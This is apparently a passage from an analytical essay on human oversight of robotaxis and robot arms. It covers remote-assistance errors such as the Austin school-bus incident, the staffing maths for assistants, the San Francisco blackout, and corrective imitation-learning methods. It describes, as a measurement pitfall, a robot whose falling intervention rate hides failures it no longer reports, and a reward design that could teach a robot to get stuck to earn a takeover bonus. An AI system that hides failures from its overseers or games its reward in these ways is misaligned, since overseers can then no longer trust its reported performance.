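Companies with driverless cars have a good reply to concerns about inattention. Their remote assistants respond to requests instead of watching cars that almost never fail, and a person who has just received a question has an obvious reason to pay attention.

But the software then has to detect that it needs help, and in a silent failure it does not. One of the Tesla owners in the interview study described such a failure at a railway crossing. The car's display showed the passing train as a line of lorries. Then the lorries vanished from the screen, and the car began to accelerate towards the train. The owner braked. A remote assistant who waits for requests would never have heard about it. (Pipkorn and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for malfunctions only, and would not count an object that the manual says the car cannot detect.)

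Suppose a driverless car makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles. Its software detects 95% of these errors in time to request help, and the human assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. The 5% of errors that go undetected and the 0.95% that get a wrong answer cause one harm per 168,000 miles. Perfect assistants would improve this only to one per 200,000 miles. Software that detected 99% of errors would improve it to about one per 500,000 miles with the same assistants. In this example, improving the software's error detection makes the car much safer than training the staff better does.

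A system can reduce silent failures by requesting help more often than necessary. In its letter to Markey, Waymo writes that its cars contact staff in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that silent failures with serious consequences are rare, although crash data don't include the failures that hurt nobody.

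Requests also have to come early enough for people to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars with human drivers in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, but drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. A driverless car can avoid this problem by stopping before it requests help, but only if it detects the danger while there is still room to stop. Uber's software detected the danger in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for any remote assistant to help.

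### The school bus in Austin

The human's reply can be wrong even when the software asks in time and waits safely for it. Texas officials reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

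About a month later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

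Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The Waymo car broke the law only after a person intervened. Under the definition used here, this counts as an ordinary, completed intervention, so an intervention rate would not distinguish it from one in which the person answered correctly.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Motional wrote that its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the remote agent suggests. Tesla was more guarded and referred to a "validated safety envelope" with limits on speed and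 acceleration.

These claims are plausible for advice about where to drive. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait. Waymo has published a video of this. The school-bus question was different because the software needed a fact it had not been able to establish itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A car can reliably overrule a person only when it has better information, and it often requests help because it lacks that information.

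A company could still make such errors less likely by having the software keep the vehicle stopped when an assistant's answer conflicts with its own evidence of flashing lights, or by requiring a second assistant's opinion before the vehicle passes anything that might be a school bus. Waiting an extra minute behind a bus with no active signals does far less harm than hitting a child. A second assistant would help less if both saw the same unclear video, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

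The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said no. It is also investigating a later case, on 25 March, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Delay and the remote view

Markey's office asks whether the assistant in Austin might have seen outdated information because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the staff. The companies gave the senator these figures for one-way latency:

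| Company | Latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Waymo | 150 to US staff, 250 to staff abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 from staff to car |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office treats the variation in latency as a safety risk and criticises Waymo for the slower connection to its staff in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

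When a remote assistant advises a car, the transmission delay matters much less than the time the assistant takes to read the question and answer it. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 40 metres in three seconds. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that it does not design requests to help with avoiding collisions. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car already waiting behind a bus. The assistant in the January case was in Michigan, so the longer delay to the Philippines cannot explain the answer.

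Latency matters far more when a person steers the car remotely. Tesla's staff may take direct control of its cars in rare cases, so its missing latency figure would have been the most useful. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training.

A remote assistant also sees less than a person in the car. Motional's staff can use the exterior cameras and sensors but get no sound or video from the cabin. Zoox says its staff can see and hear what the car's system does. This helps them understand why the car stopped, but a dirty lens or a parked van can block their view as well as the software's. Unlike a safety driver, who has watched the scene develop, an assistant joins partway through and usually leaves within seconds.

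Waymo's remote assistants may also feel pressure to answer quickly, because the company measures them on handling time as well as correctness. After a mistake, Waymo suspends them from live work until they have retrained. An outside auditor reviewed Waymo's training and procedures in 2025. The share of wrong answers would help most in judging remote assistance, but none of the companies gave Markey that number.

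## How many people are needed, and what happens when many machines ask at once

Correct answers are of little use if nobody is free to give them. The third premise holds that a small enough staff can handle the interventions, even at peak demand. A simple rule gives the average workload:

busy assistants = vehicles on the road × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

Suppose 600 driverless cars are on the road, each car requests help once every two hours, and an assistant takes two minutes to answer each request. The fleet sends 300 requests an hour, which take 600 minutes, or ten hours, to answer, so ten assistants are busy on average.

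The last term in the rule, the average time per request, is easy to forget. Suppose 80% of requests are confirmations that take 30 seconds and 20% are difficult cases that take eight minutes, which also averages two minutes. If engineers eliminate every confirmation, requests fall by 80% but the workload falls by only 20%. Software that learns the easy cases first can therefore cut its intervention rate sharply while the operator still needs most of its staff.

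### Spare capacity and shared staff

Ten assistants would not be enough for the fleet of 600, because requests arrive irregularly and an assistant cannot use idle time to answer requests that have not yet arrived. Suppose a single assistant answers requests in order and each takes 30 seconds on average. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive independently and vary in length, the average wait is 30 seconds if the assistant is busy half the time, two minutes if busy 80% of the time, and nine and a half minutes if busy 95% of the time.

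Large teams need proportionally less spare capacity, because random peaks in one part of the fleet tend to coincide with lulls in another. If *a* is the average workload from the staffing rule and *k* is the number of assistants, the share of requests that find everyone busy is

(aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Telephone engineers have long used this formula to decide how many lines an exchange needs. It assumes that a request is lost if it arrives when everyone is busy. The table applies the formula to cars that each need two minutes of help every two hours, with at most 1% of requests arriving when everyone is busy.

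| Cars on the road | Assistants busy on average | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 600 | 10 | 18 | 33 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 117 | 51 |

The supervision ratio more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, although each car needs help equally often in every row. An operator can therefore report a better ratio every year by growing its fleet, without improving its software. Ten cities with 60 cars each would need 50 assistants if every city had its own team, but only 18 if they shared one team.

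According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an assistant returns to a general pool after each request and can then help any other car. But the software matches each request only with someone certified for that type of task, and a senior team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. Each speciality is a smaller pool and needs its own spare capacity.

### Supervising merges from a distance

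A car merging onto a highway cannot wait for a remote supervisor's answer the way a car stopped at roadworks can. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studies how many people it would take to supervise these merges. In its model, driverless cars enter a ring road, which represents a long highway, from several on-ramps. A remote supervisor takes control of a merging car if it and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a window of five to eight seconds, the time people needed to take over safely in an earlier experiment.

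The model uses the deliberately cautious assumption that every car might accelerate as hard as it can, so many of the merges it assigns to a supervisor would have gone well without one.

Their first theorem applies the telephone formula to these merges. The workload *a* is the number of merging cars per hour, times the chance that another car could reach the merge point, times the hours a supervisor spends on each merge. The formula then gives the share of risky merges that nobody supervises.

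The second theorem shows how driverless cars already on the highway could reduce the workload by making room. A cooperative car can slow down before the merge point, which also holds back the human drivers behind it. Let *d* be the fraction of the ring that a human driver could cover within the time window. Without cooperation, *d* is also the chance that this driver could reach a given merge point in time. With *S* cooperative cars spread at random around the ring, the chance falls to

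(1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) ÷ (S + 1)

For *d* = 0.1 and five cooperative cars, this is 7.8% instead of 10%. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperative cars, it falls to 5.6%, and to 3.2% with 15 cooperative cars.

These reductions matter because the share of unsupervised merges falls steeply once a team has spare capacity. When cooperative driverless cars made up 30% of traffic, the team in the model could supervise 99.9999% of risky merges, compared with just over 90% without cooperation. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* gives the ratio in the cooperative case as one supervisor to 47 driverless cars. With cooperation, the number of supervisors needed tended to fall as driverless cars became more common.

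"Covered" means only that a supervisor was available, and the merge could still go wrong if the supervisor made a mistake. The result also depends on taking over a car remotely at highway speed, which nobody does commercially and which would make the delays discussed above much more dangerous. The finding that preventing requests works better than hiring more people to answer them probably still applies to existing services.

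Hickert and colleagues estimate that even without cooperation, one supervisor could in theory serve 18 cars if each highway trip lasted 18 minutes and included one merge that took a full minute of the supervisor's time. That figure allows the supervisor no time between tasks.

### What Waymo's 70 assistants reveal

The best public figures for a real service come from Waymo, which reported on 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles and that the fleet drives over four million miles a week. That is about 23,800 miles an hour across the fleet, or 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty.

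An estimate of how often the cars need help depends on how long a request takes and how much of the time assistants are busy, and Waymo publishes neither number. The table shows the average distance between requests under different assumptions about both. It leaves out requests that the software resolves before they take up an assistant's time.

| Assumed time per request | Assistants busy 10% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 80% |
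|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9 miles | 2 miles | 1 mile |
| 30 seconds | 28 miles | 6 miles | 4 miles |
| 5 minutes | 283 miles | 57 miles | 35 miles |

All of these distances are compatible with one assistant per 43 vehicles. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about one for every ten miles driven. If assistants are busy half the time, there would be nearly two requests per ride if each took 30 seconds, and about one for every six rides if each took five minutes. Waymo wrote in its letter that interactions typically last "only seconds", which makes the upper rows more likely. But some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, so even an exact count of requests would overstate how often the driving software needs help.

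A high ratio of cars to assistants limits how much of the driving can involve a person. If the cars average 15 mph while on the road, about 1,600 are out at any moment, or 23 per assistant. Even if all 70 assistants were always helping one car each, only 4.4% of those cars would be getting help. At half that workload, the share would be 2.2%, within the 2 to 4% that Cruise reported in 2023.

The ratio shows that the system drives without human input for the vast majority of the time. It doesn't show what share of situations the system handles alone, because a car that needs a ten-second confirmation every two miles would fit the same ratio. Human Progress, which reposted an investment newsletter's comment on the disclosure, is therefore wrong to present the ratio as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input.

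### Ratios in China

Chinese ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's because they often count people who do a different job. In November 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* allowed fully autonomous taxis to operate in designated areas without anyone on board, if the city approved. Operators had to provide at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, and the officers had to be able to take control in an emergency.

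A research institute of the ministry later drafted a standard for this job. The standard's explanatory notes, 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), describe an officer at a remote driving console who monitors the cars and their surroundings during normal operation. If something goes wrong, the officer may take over the driving or pull the car over. The officer is more like a safety driver who watches three cars than a Waymo assistant who waits for questions. In principle, the officer can notice a silent failure, but the work can also lead to the inattention described in the previous section.

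| Date | Source of the ratio | Vehicles per person | Whom the ratio counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Chinese transport ministry | At most 3 | Officers who monitor cars and can take over |
| Early 2025 | Pony.ai | 20 | Remote operators |
| End of 2025 | Pony.ai (target) | 30 | Remote operators |
| February 2026 | Waymo | 43 | Assistants who answer requests, against the whole fleet |

The two figures for Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, come from its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, as reported in a newsletter reposted by Human Progress. According to the newsletter, the rule of one officer to three cars has since loosened. A looser rule would permit more cars per person with the same software, and so would a larger fleet or a change from continuous monitoring to answering requests. The rise from 3 to 20 therefore does not show that Pony.ai's cars needed help almost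 seven times less often.

According to *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026), the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide employ remote staff who can drive the cars. A person steering one car cannot help another until it is safe to let go, so handling the same number of requests would take more staff than under Waymo's system.

### What the ratio means for cost

Suppose a remote worker costs $30 an hour, including overheads. With one worker for every three cars, this adds $10 to the hourly cost of running each car. The added cost falls to $1.50 with 20 cars per worker, about 70 cents with 43, and 30 cents with 100, so most of the saving comes from going from three cars per worker to 20.

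At the same assumed wage, Waymo's 70 posts would cost about $350,000 a week, or 88 cents per ride, which is modest compared with a typical taxi fare. The true cost is probably lower, since about half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo describes its assistants as a relatively small part of the staff that supports its fleet.

Pony.ai probably needed the early part of the saving. *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY*, a company results announcement, reports that its newest cars in Shenzhen earned 394 yuan each in net revenue on their best day. If a remote worker costs 40 yuan an hour, round-the-clock cover with one worker for every three cars would cost 320 yuan per car per day, most of that revenue. With one worker for every 20 cars it would cost 48 yuan, and with one for every 30 it would cost 32.

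Operators therefore have a strong financial reason to go beyond three cars per person, but a much weaker one to go from 40 to 100. At those higher ratios, the better reason to reduce requests may be the risk of many cars sending them at once.

### When the requests have a common cause

The telephone formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so one car needing help does not change the chance that another will. If 70 assistants are busy half the time, the formula predicts that fewer than one request in ten million will find them all occupied. An operator relying on this number would conclude that it had far too many staff.

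Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, and 800 cars each need a 30-second confirmation after every five minutes of driving. Answering them promptly would require about 73 assistants, but only 35 of the 70 are free because the others are busy with ordinary requests elsewhere. Those 35 can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only about once every 11 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and nearly six waiting for a free assistant. At any moment, more than half of the cars are stopped at a dark traffic light.

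In this example, the cars drive as well as they did the day before, and each request is easy to answer. The shortage arises only because the requests come at the same time. The stopped cars can then make it worse by blocking traffic and creating new situations in which other cars may need help.

Sharing assistants between cities helps because those who are free elsewhere can help the city with the power cut. But it also spreads the delay, since a car at roadworks in Phoenix may have to wait behind hundreds of cars in San Francisco. The operator could reserve some assistants for each city, but would lose part of the benefit of sharing.

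### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Waymo later told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. Around 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up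 efforts to park or recall its cars.

Waymo does not explain why the surge came at 5 pm. The sun had set minutes earlier, so darkness may have made the dead lights harder to recognise, and evening traffic may have made the intersections more confusing.

The 1,593 stops of two minutes or more mentioned earlier average almost two per vehicle, though nearly all ended with the car driving on by itself. Some didn't involve dark traffic lights, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting at one for an assistant. But it also leaves out delays shorter than two minutes.

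Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move by hand, and it declined to speculate about how its cars affected their work more generally. Two is the minimum number of times its cars obstructed emergency crews, because the count excludes any crew that waited behind a stationary car or went around it.

Requesting help even when the software is fairly confident reduces silent errors, but in San Francisco these requests created a queue. Waymo says its cars handled the dark traffic lights correctly in the vast majority of cases. A fixed threshold for requesting help is hard to defend, because an unnecessary confirmation takes a few seconds when assistants are free but can block an intersection for minutes when hundreds of cars are waiting.

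Besides the blackout marking described earlier, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert should let it act sooner than it did in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Hiring enough people to answer every request promptly would have been a poor alternative, since most of them would have been idle on an ordinary day.

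Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Reducing the number of cars works for a surge from any cause, but it works slowly, because a car already stuck at an intersection may still need remote help before it can leave the road.

### The Fourth of July and later surprises

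On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in heavy traffic near the Presidio after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed a tow truck. Waymo blamed the congestion. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that the cars blocked traffic and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

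The fixes from December would have done little here, because remote assistants can't recharge a car. Retrieval crews were the scarce resource, and the staffing rule applies to them too. If 40 cars each need 45 minutes of work, that is 30 hours in total, so ten crews would need three hours, plus the time to get through the traffic that trapped the cars.

The date of a fireworks display is known in advance, so an operator can charge its cars beforehand and keep them away. Other surges will be harder to foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to 15 US cities and beyond. An assistant can deal with such a situation if it affects a single car. If it affects 800 cars at once and 35 assistants are free, clearing the queue takes about 11 minutes at 30 seconds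 per answer, but almost two hours at five minutes per answer.

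## How human corrections are used to train the system

The fourth premise is that each intervention yields data that lowers the future intervention rate. If this were true of every intervention, the surges in San Francisco would worry operators less. Roboticists have tested the premise more openly than car companies, because they can retrain a robot arm on its operator's corrections and publish how much help it needs in the next round. In most of their experiments, the robots need less help after a few rounds. But many of the corrections are poor, and some of the largest gains have come from the robots' own successes and failures.

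### Why copying an expert is not enough

The simplest way to train a robot by example is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task many times by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict the person's action from the camera images and the position of the arm. The trained network is the robot's policy. It works reasonably well while the robot stays close to what the person demonstrated. But a small error, such as a gripper that ends up a centimetre too far left, puts the robot in a situation the person never demonstrated. The policy wasn't trained on that situation, so its next action is likely to be worse.

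Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends half a step off course in a 100-step task and about 48 steps off course in a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times as long produces almost a hundred times as much error. If it could recover within ten steps, the longer task would produce only about ten times as much.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the classic remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in 2011. The robot acts, an expert suggests what it should have done in the situations it reached, and these suggestions are added to the training data. According to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the growth of error from quadratic to linear. But according to *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), people find it hard to judge the right action in a situation they would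 never have got into, unless they can try it out. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger, 2019), the person therefore takes control of the robot, and the policy trains on what the person does.

Hoque and colleagues compared these approaches on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every policy started from the same 30 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning then received enough extra demonstrations to roughly match the amount of human control in the other methods. It succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger in 57, so corrections evidently taught the robot more than a similar amount of ordinary demonstration.

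### From a takeover to a new policy

Sirius, the framework by Liu and colleagues described earlier, turns this idea into a routine for robots at work. One of its tasks is to fit two gears onto their shafts:

1. An operator demonstrates the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The robot starts work while the operator watches.
3. If the robot is about to fail, the operator takes over, fixes the problem and hands back control.
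4. The system stores every action with a label that shows whether the person or the robot was in control.
5. It gives each type of action a weight and trains a new policy on all the data so far.
6. The new policy goes onto the robot, and the next round begins.

Corrections are scarce, so Sirius raises their share to half of the training mix and leaves the share of demonstrations unchanged. It gives no weight to the last 15 robot actions before a takeover. The operator took about two seconds to react, so those actions probably include the mistake. The table applies this rule to an invented set of recordings.

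| Type of action | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Correction | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

In simulation, policies did best when corrections made up about half of the training data. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting old recordings to save memory. On one task, when they discarded the attempts with the fewest interventions first, a policy trained on 500 recordings did at least as well as one trained on the full set of more than 3,000, so many of the routine successes had added almost nothing.

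Over three rounds, the share of time under human control fell on all four tasks, two simulated and two physical. Each task had only one operator, who might have intervened less because they came to trust the robot more. But the policies also succeeded more often in tests without help, so growing trust can't explain the whole improvement. Each round lasted until the operator had supplied a fixed amount of correction, which takes longer as the robot improves. This is one reason progress may slow in the long run.

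### When the robot requests help

In HG-DAgger and Sirius, someone has to watch each robot continuously. Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger so that the robot requests help itself, based on two tests. The novelty test compares the next actions chosen by several policies trained on different samples of the human data. If the actions differ widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in the data. A familiar situation can still be difficult, for example when the ring is wedged against the cylinder, so the risk test estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position.

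The robot hands over control if either measure exceeds its threshold. It resumes once its intended action is close to the person's and the estimated risk has dropped below a second, stricter threshold. The stricter threshold prevents control from passing back and forth too often.

Users of ThriftyDAgger choose a target rate of requests for human help, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets these thresholds so that about 1% of the situations the robot has already visited exceed each one. The intervention rate therefore depends partly on the target the user chose.

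Ten people tried the system with three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, even though the participants played a card-matching game between requests. The average was 5.1 when the participants had no card game but had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to take over.

Novelty can be a poor guide to when a person would step in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give two examples from a driving simulator in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. A test based on disagreement between policies failed to trigger a clearly needed takeover request when the car in front suddenly turned right. The same test triggered an unnecessary request on a curve that the software could already drive well.

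The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is designed to predict when the expert would take over. The expert supervises the first two drives. The software is then trained to score actions, with a target of −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for its own actions that differ too much from the expert's in the same situation. It requests help when its intended action scores in about the top 5% for the situations it has driven through, and resumes driving when its action and the expert's agree again. Training also spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so that the software can request help before making a mistake.

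After about 2,000 steps of expert control, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's intervention rate during training was slightly higher, at 24% of steps against 21%, so its advantage apparently came from requesting help at better moments. The experts were neural networks, which don't tire or get distracted, so it is still unclear how well AIM would work with people.

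In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested physical robot arms that request human help. Their detector compares the robot's attempt so far with recorded demonstrations and sends an alert when it differs too much from even the closest one. The first available operator then takes over. If the robot has made the task impossible, for instance by tipping over a cup of marbles, the arm moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. The recording then shows the task done properly from that point on.

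The robot arms poured marbles into a bowl, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. Over three rounds, with retraining after each of the first two, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points under ARMADA and 8.8 points under Sirius. The success rate also rose more than four times as much under ARMADA as under Sirius.

The comparison of intervention rates makes ARMADA look better than it should. Moving back and restoring the scene required more human control in the first round, so its rate started higher and could fall further. If ARMADA had started at 50% and Sirius at 20%, for example, both would have cut their rates by a little under half.

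ARMADA's detector was nearly 95% accurate on average, but in one comparison it missed 22% of the failed attempts to hang up the mug. These missed failures were harmless only because the worst outcome was a mug on the table. After retraining, the robot still misjudged how far the mug was rotated and how deeply the gripper had grasped it. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections cannot fully solve such problems, because the robot fails to perceive the situation that calls for the correct movement.

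### How good the corrections are

All the methods so far treat corrections as worth copying. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They scored the actions with a separately trained model that estimated how quickly each would lead to success. Depending on the participant, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in.

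The set-up may explain part of this. Participants used a desktop controller that could not rotate the gripper, and the trained estimate may score a sensible grasp from the left too low if most of its training data came from grasps on the right. Even so, the result casts some doubt on methods like Sirius, in which corrections make up half of the training mix.

Corrections can be useful even when they are clumsy. The participants tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, and a clumsy movement can be enough to free it. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections mainly as hints. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus for actions like the person's but leaves it free to find better ones. The bonus must not spread to the steps before the takeover, or the robot would learn to get stuck, because getting stuck leads to a takeover and then the bonus.

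A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded. Humans controlled the robot for 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25.2% with the other method.

### Learning from the failure itself

Q-OIL is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains on the outcomes of actions. The software typically receives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and it learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to that reward. This lets it learn from failures. If a robot drops a pen and the attempt ends there, reinforcement learning can lower its estimate for the grip that led to the drop, whereas behaviour cloning has no human action to copy.

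*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts to help train a system that controls a physical robot arm. One network, trained only on human actions from successful attempts, proposes several short sequences of movement. A second network, called the critic, is trained on all the data, including the failures, and scores the proposals. The arm carries out the one with the highest score.

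Mulligan also changes the starting positions from which the robot practises. For one policy, 95% of failures came from 25% of the starting positions, so an operator who places the objects at random spends most of the session watching the robot repeat what it can already do. Mulligan starts part of each round from positions where the robot has just failed, and the rest from positions far from any it has tried. The operator corrects a serious mistake, then puts the objects back and demonstrates the whole task. A correction after a dropped pen teaches the robot to pick the pen up again, but the full demonstration shows how to carry it without dropping it.

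The robots started with 100 demonstrations per task and went through five rounds of supervised practice. Afterwards each policy made 50 attempts at each task without help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | Mulligan without the critic | Mulligan with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen into a tight holder | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Thread a nut onto a peg | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Press a cable into two clips | 18% | 28% | 34% |

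Most of the improvement comes from how Mulligan chooses what to practise and from its extra demonstrations. The critic helped on all three tasks, but each gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. These results therefore support learning from failures less strongly than they support practising where the robot fails.

During practice, the robot and its operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. The share of time under human control generally declined, though not steadily. On the cable task it fell from 44.2% in the first round to 35.7% in the fourth, then rose to 39.3% in the fifth. By then the robot alone could complete only about a third of its cable attempts, so a robot and operator can evidently provide a reliable service together long before the robot is reliable by itself.

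### Sharing experience between 96 robots

A correction is more valuable if every robot in a fleet can learn from it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a test with up to 96 two-armed robots on five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. HG-DAgger, in which people corrected several robots in parallel, raised the average to 81.0%.

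By then, the corrections had brought the robots to about the level of the human operators, who succeeded in 80.6% of their own remote-control attempts. In the next stage, the robots practised without further corrections. When one failed, the software took the last few seconds before the failure, searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on those. Average success rose to 97.3%. With 16 robots packing phones, success was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

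These results support the idea that a deployed fleet can improve itself, but they give less support to human corrections as the main source of improvement. As the fleet grew, the gains from corrections levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third. One possible explanation in the paper is that there were too few operators to watch and correct so many robots. The fleet's own experience usually became more useful as robots were added, because each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet produced more data.

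In the second stage, people still watched for safety problems, reset the objects after each attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded. None of this work would count as intervention, so the intervention rate would be zero.

### How to tell learning from silence

As with Cruise's cars, a robot's intervention rate can fall just because it requests help less readily. Suppose two warehouse robots each handle 1,000 parcels per round, and people fix every failure for which a robot requests help. In the first round, both robots would fail on 200 parcels without help, and both request help for 90% of these. Retraining then halves robot A's failures each round. Robot B would still fail on 200 parcels each round, but the share for which it requests help falls from 90% to 45% and then to 22.5%.

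| Round | Interventions per 1,000 parcels, A and B | Missed failures, A | Missed failures, B | Success without help, A | Success without help, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 155 | 95% | 80% |

The intervention rates are identical, although B has learned only not to request help. Hoque and colleagues found a real example when they removed the novelty test from ThriftyDAgger. With a person available to help, the reduced version made 0.33 requests per successful attempt and succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, while the full version made 1.35 requests per successful attempt and succeeded in all 20.

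The last two columns of the table show results from held-out tests, in which the robot starts from positions that did not appear in its training and works without help. Ankile and colleagues ran 2,550 such attempts. In each round, they tested every policy from the same positions, and the operator did not know which policy was running. They kept the tests separate from practice partly because operators sometimes take over when the robot would have succeeded anyway, which makes takeovers an unreliable count of failures.

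Held-out tests can also show progress that isn't visible in the intervention rate. In the last round of practice on the cable task, people controlled the Mulligan robot 39.3% of the time and the HG-DAgger robot 35.1% of the time, yet the Mulligan robot did better in the tests. It had probably needed more help because it was practising from harder positions.

### From a few rounds to years of service

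These experiments show that the loop can work on a fixed task over three to five rounds, but a commercial service has to keep improving for years while its surroundings change. The 96-robot training run lasted just under eight hours, including an hour's break. Even a laboratory can change enough to undo progress. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of eight from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the lab.

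Corrections in a commercial service may also contain less information than those in the robot experiments. When an operator takes over a robot arm, the recording shows every movement needed to finish the task, whereas a remote assistant who tells a car that the left lane is closed answers only one question. A large fleet may make up for this with the number of answers it collects, but the robot experiments don't test that.

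Rare, dangerous failures are the hardest to learn from and to test for. In the 96-robot study, each policy made 120 test attempts per task. Even 120 attempts without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A hazard that occurs once in 30,000 attempts would, on average, give the robot one correction to learn from over that many attempts, and only if somebody noticed it.

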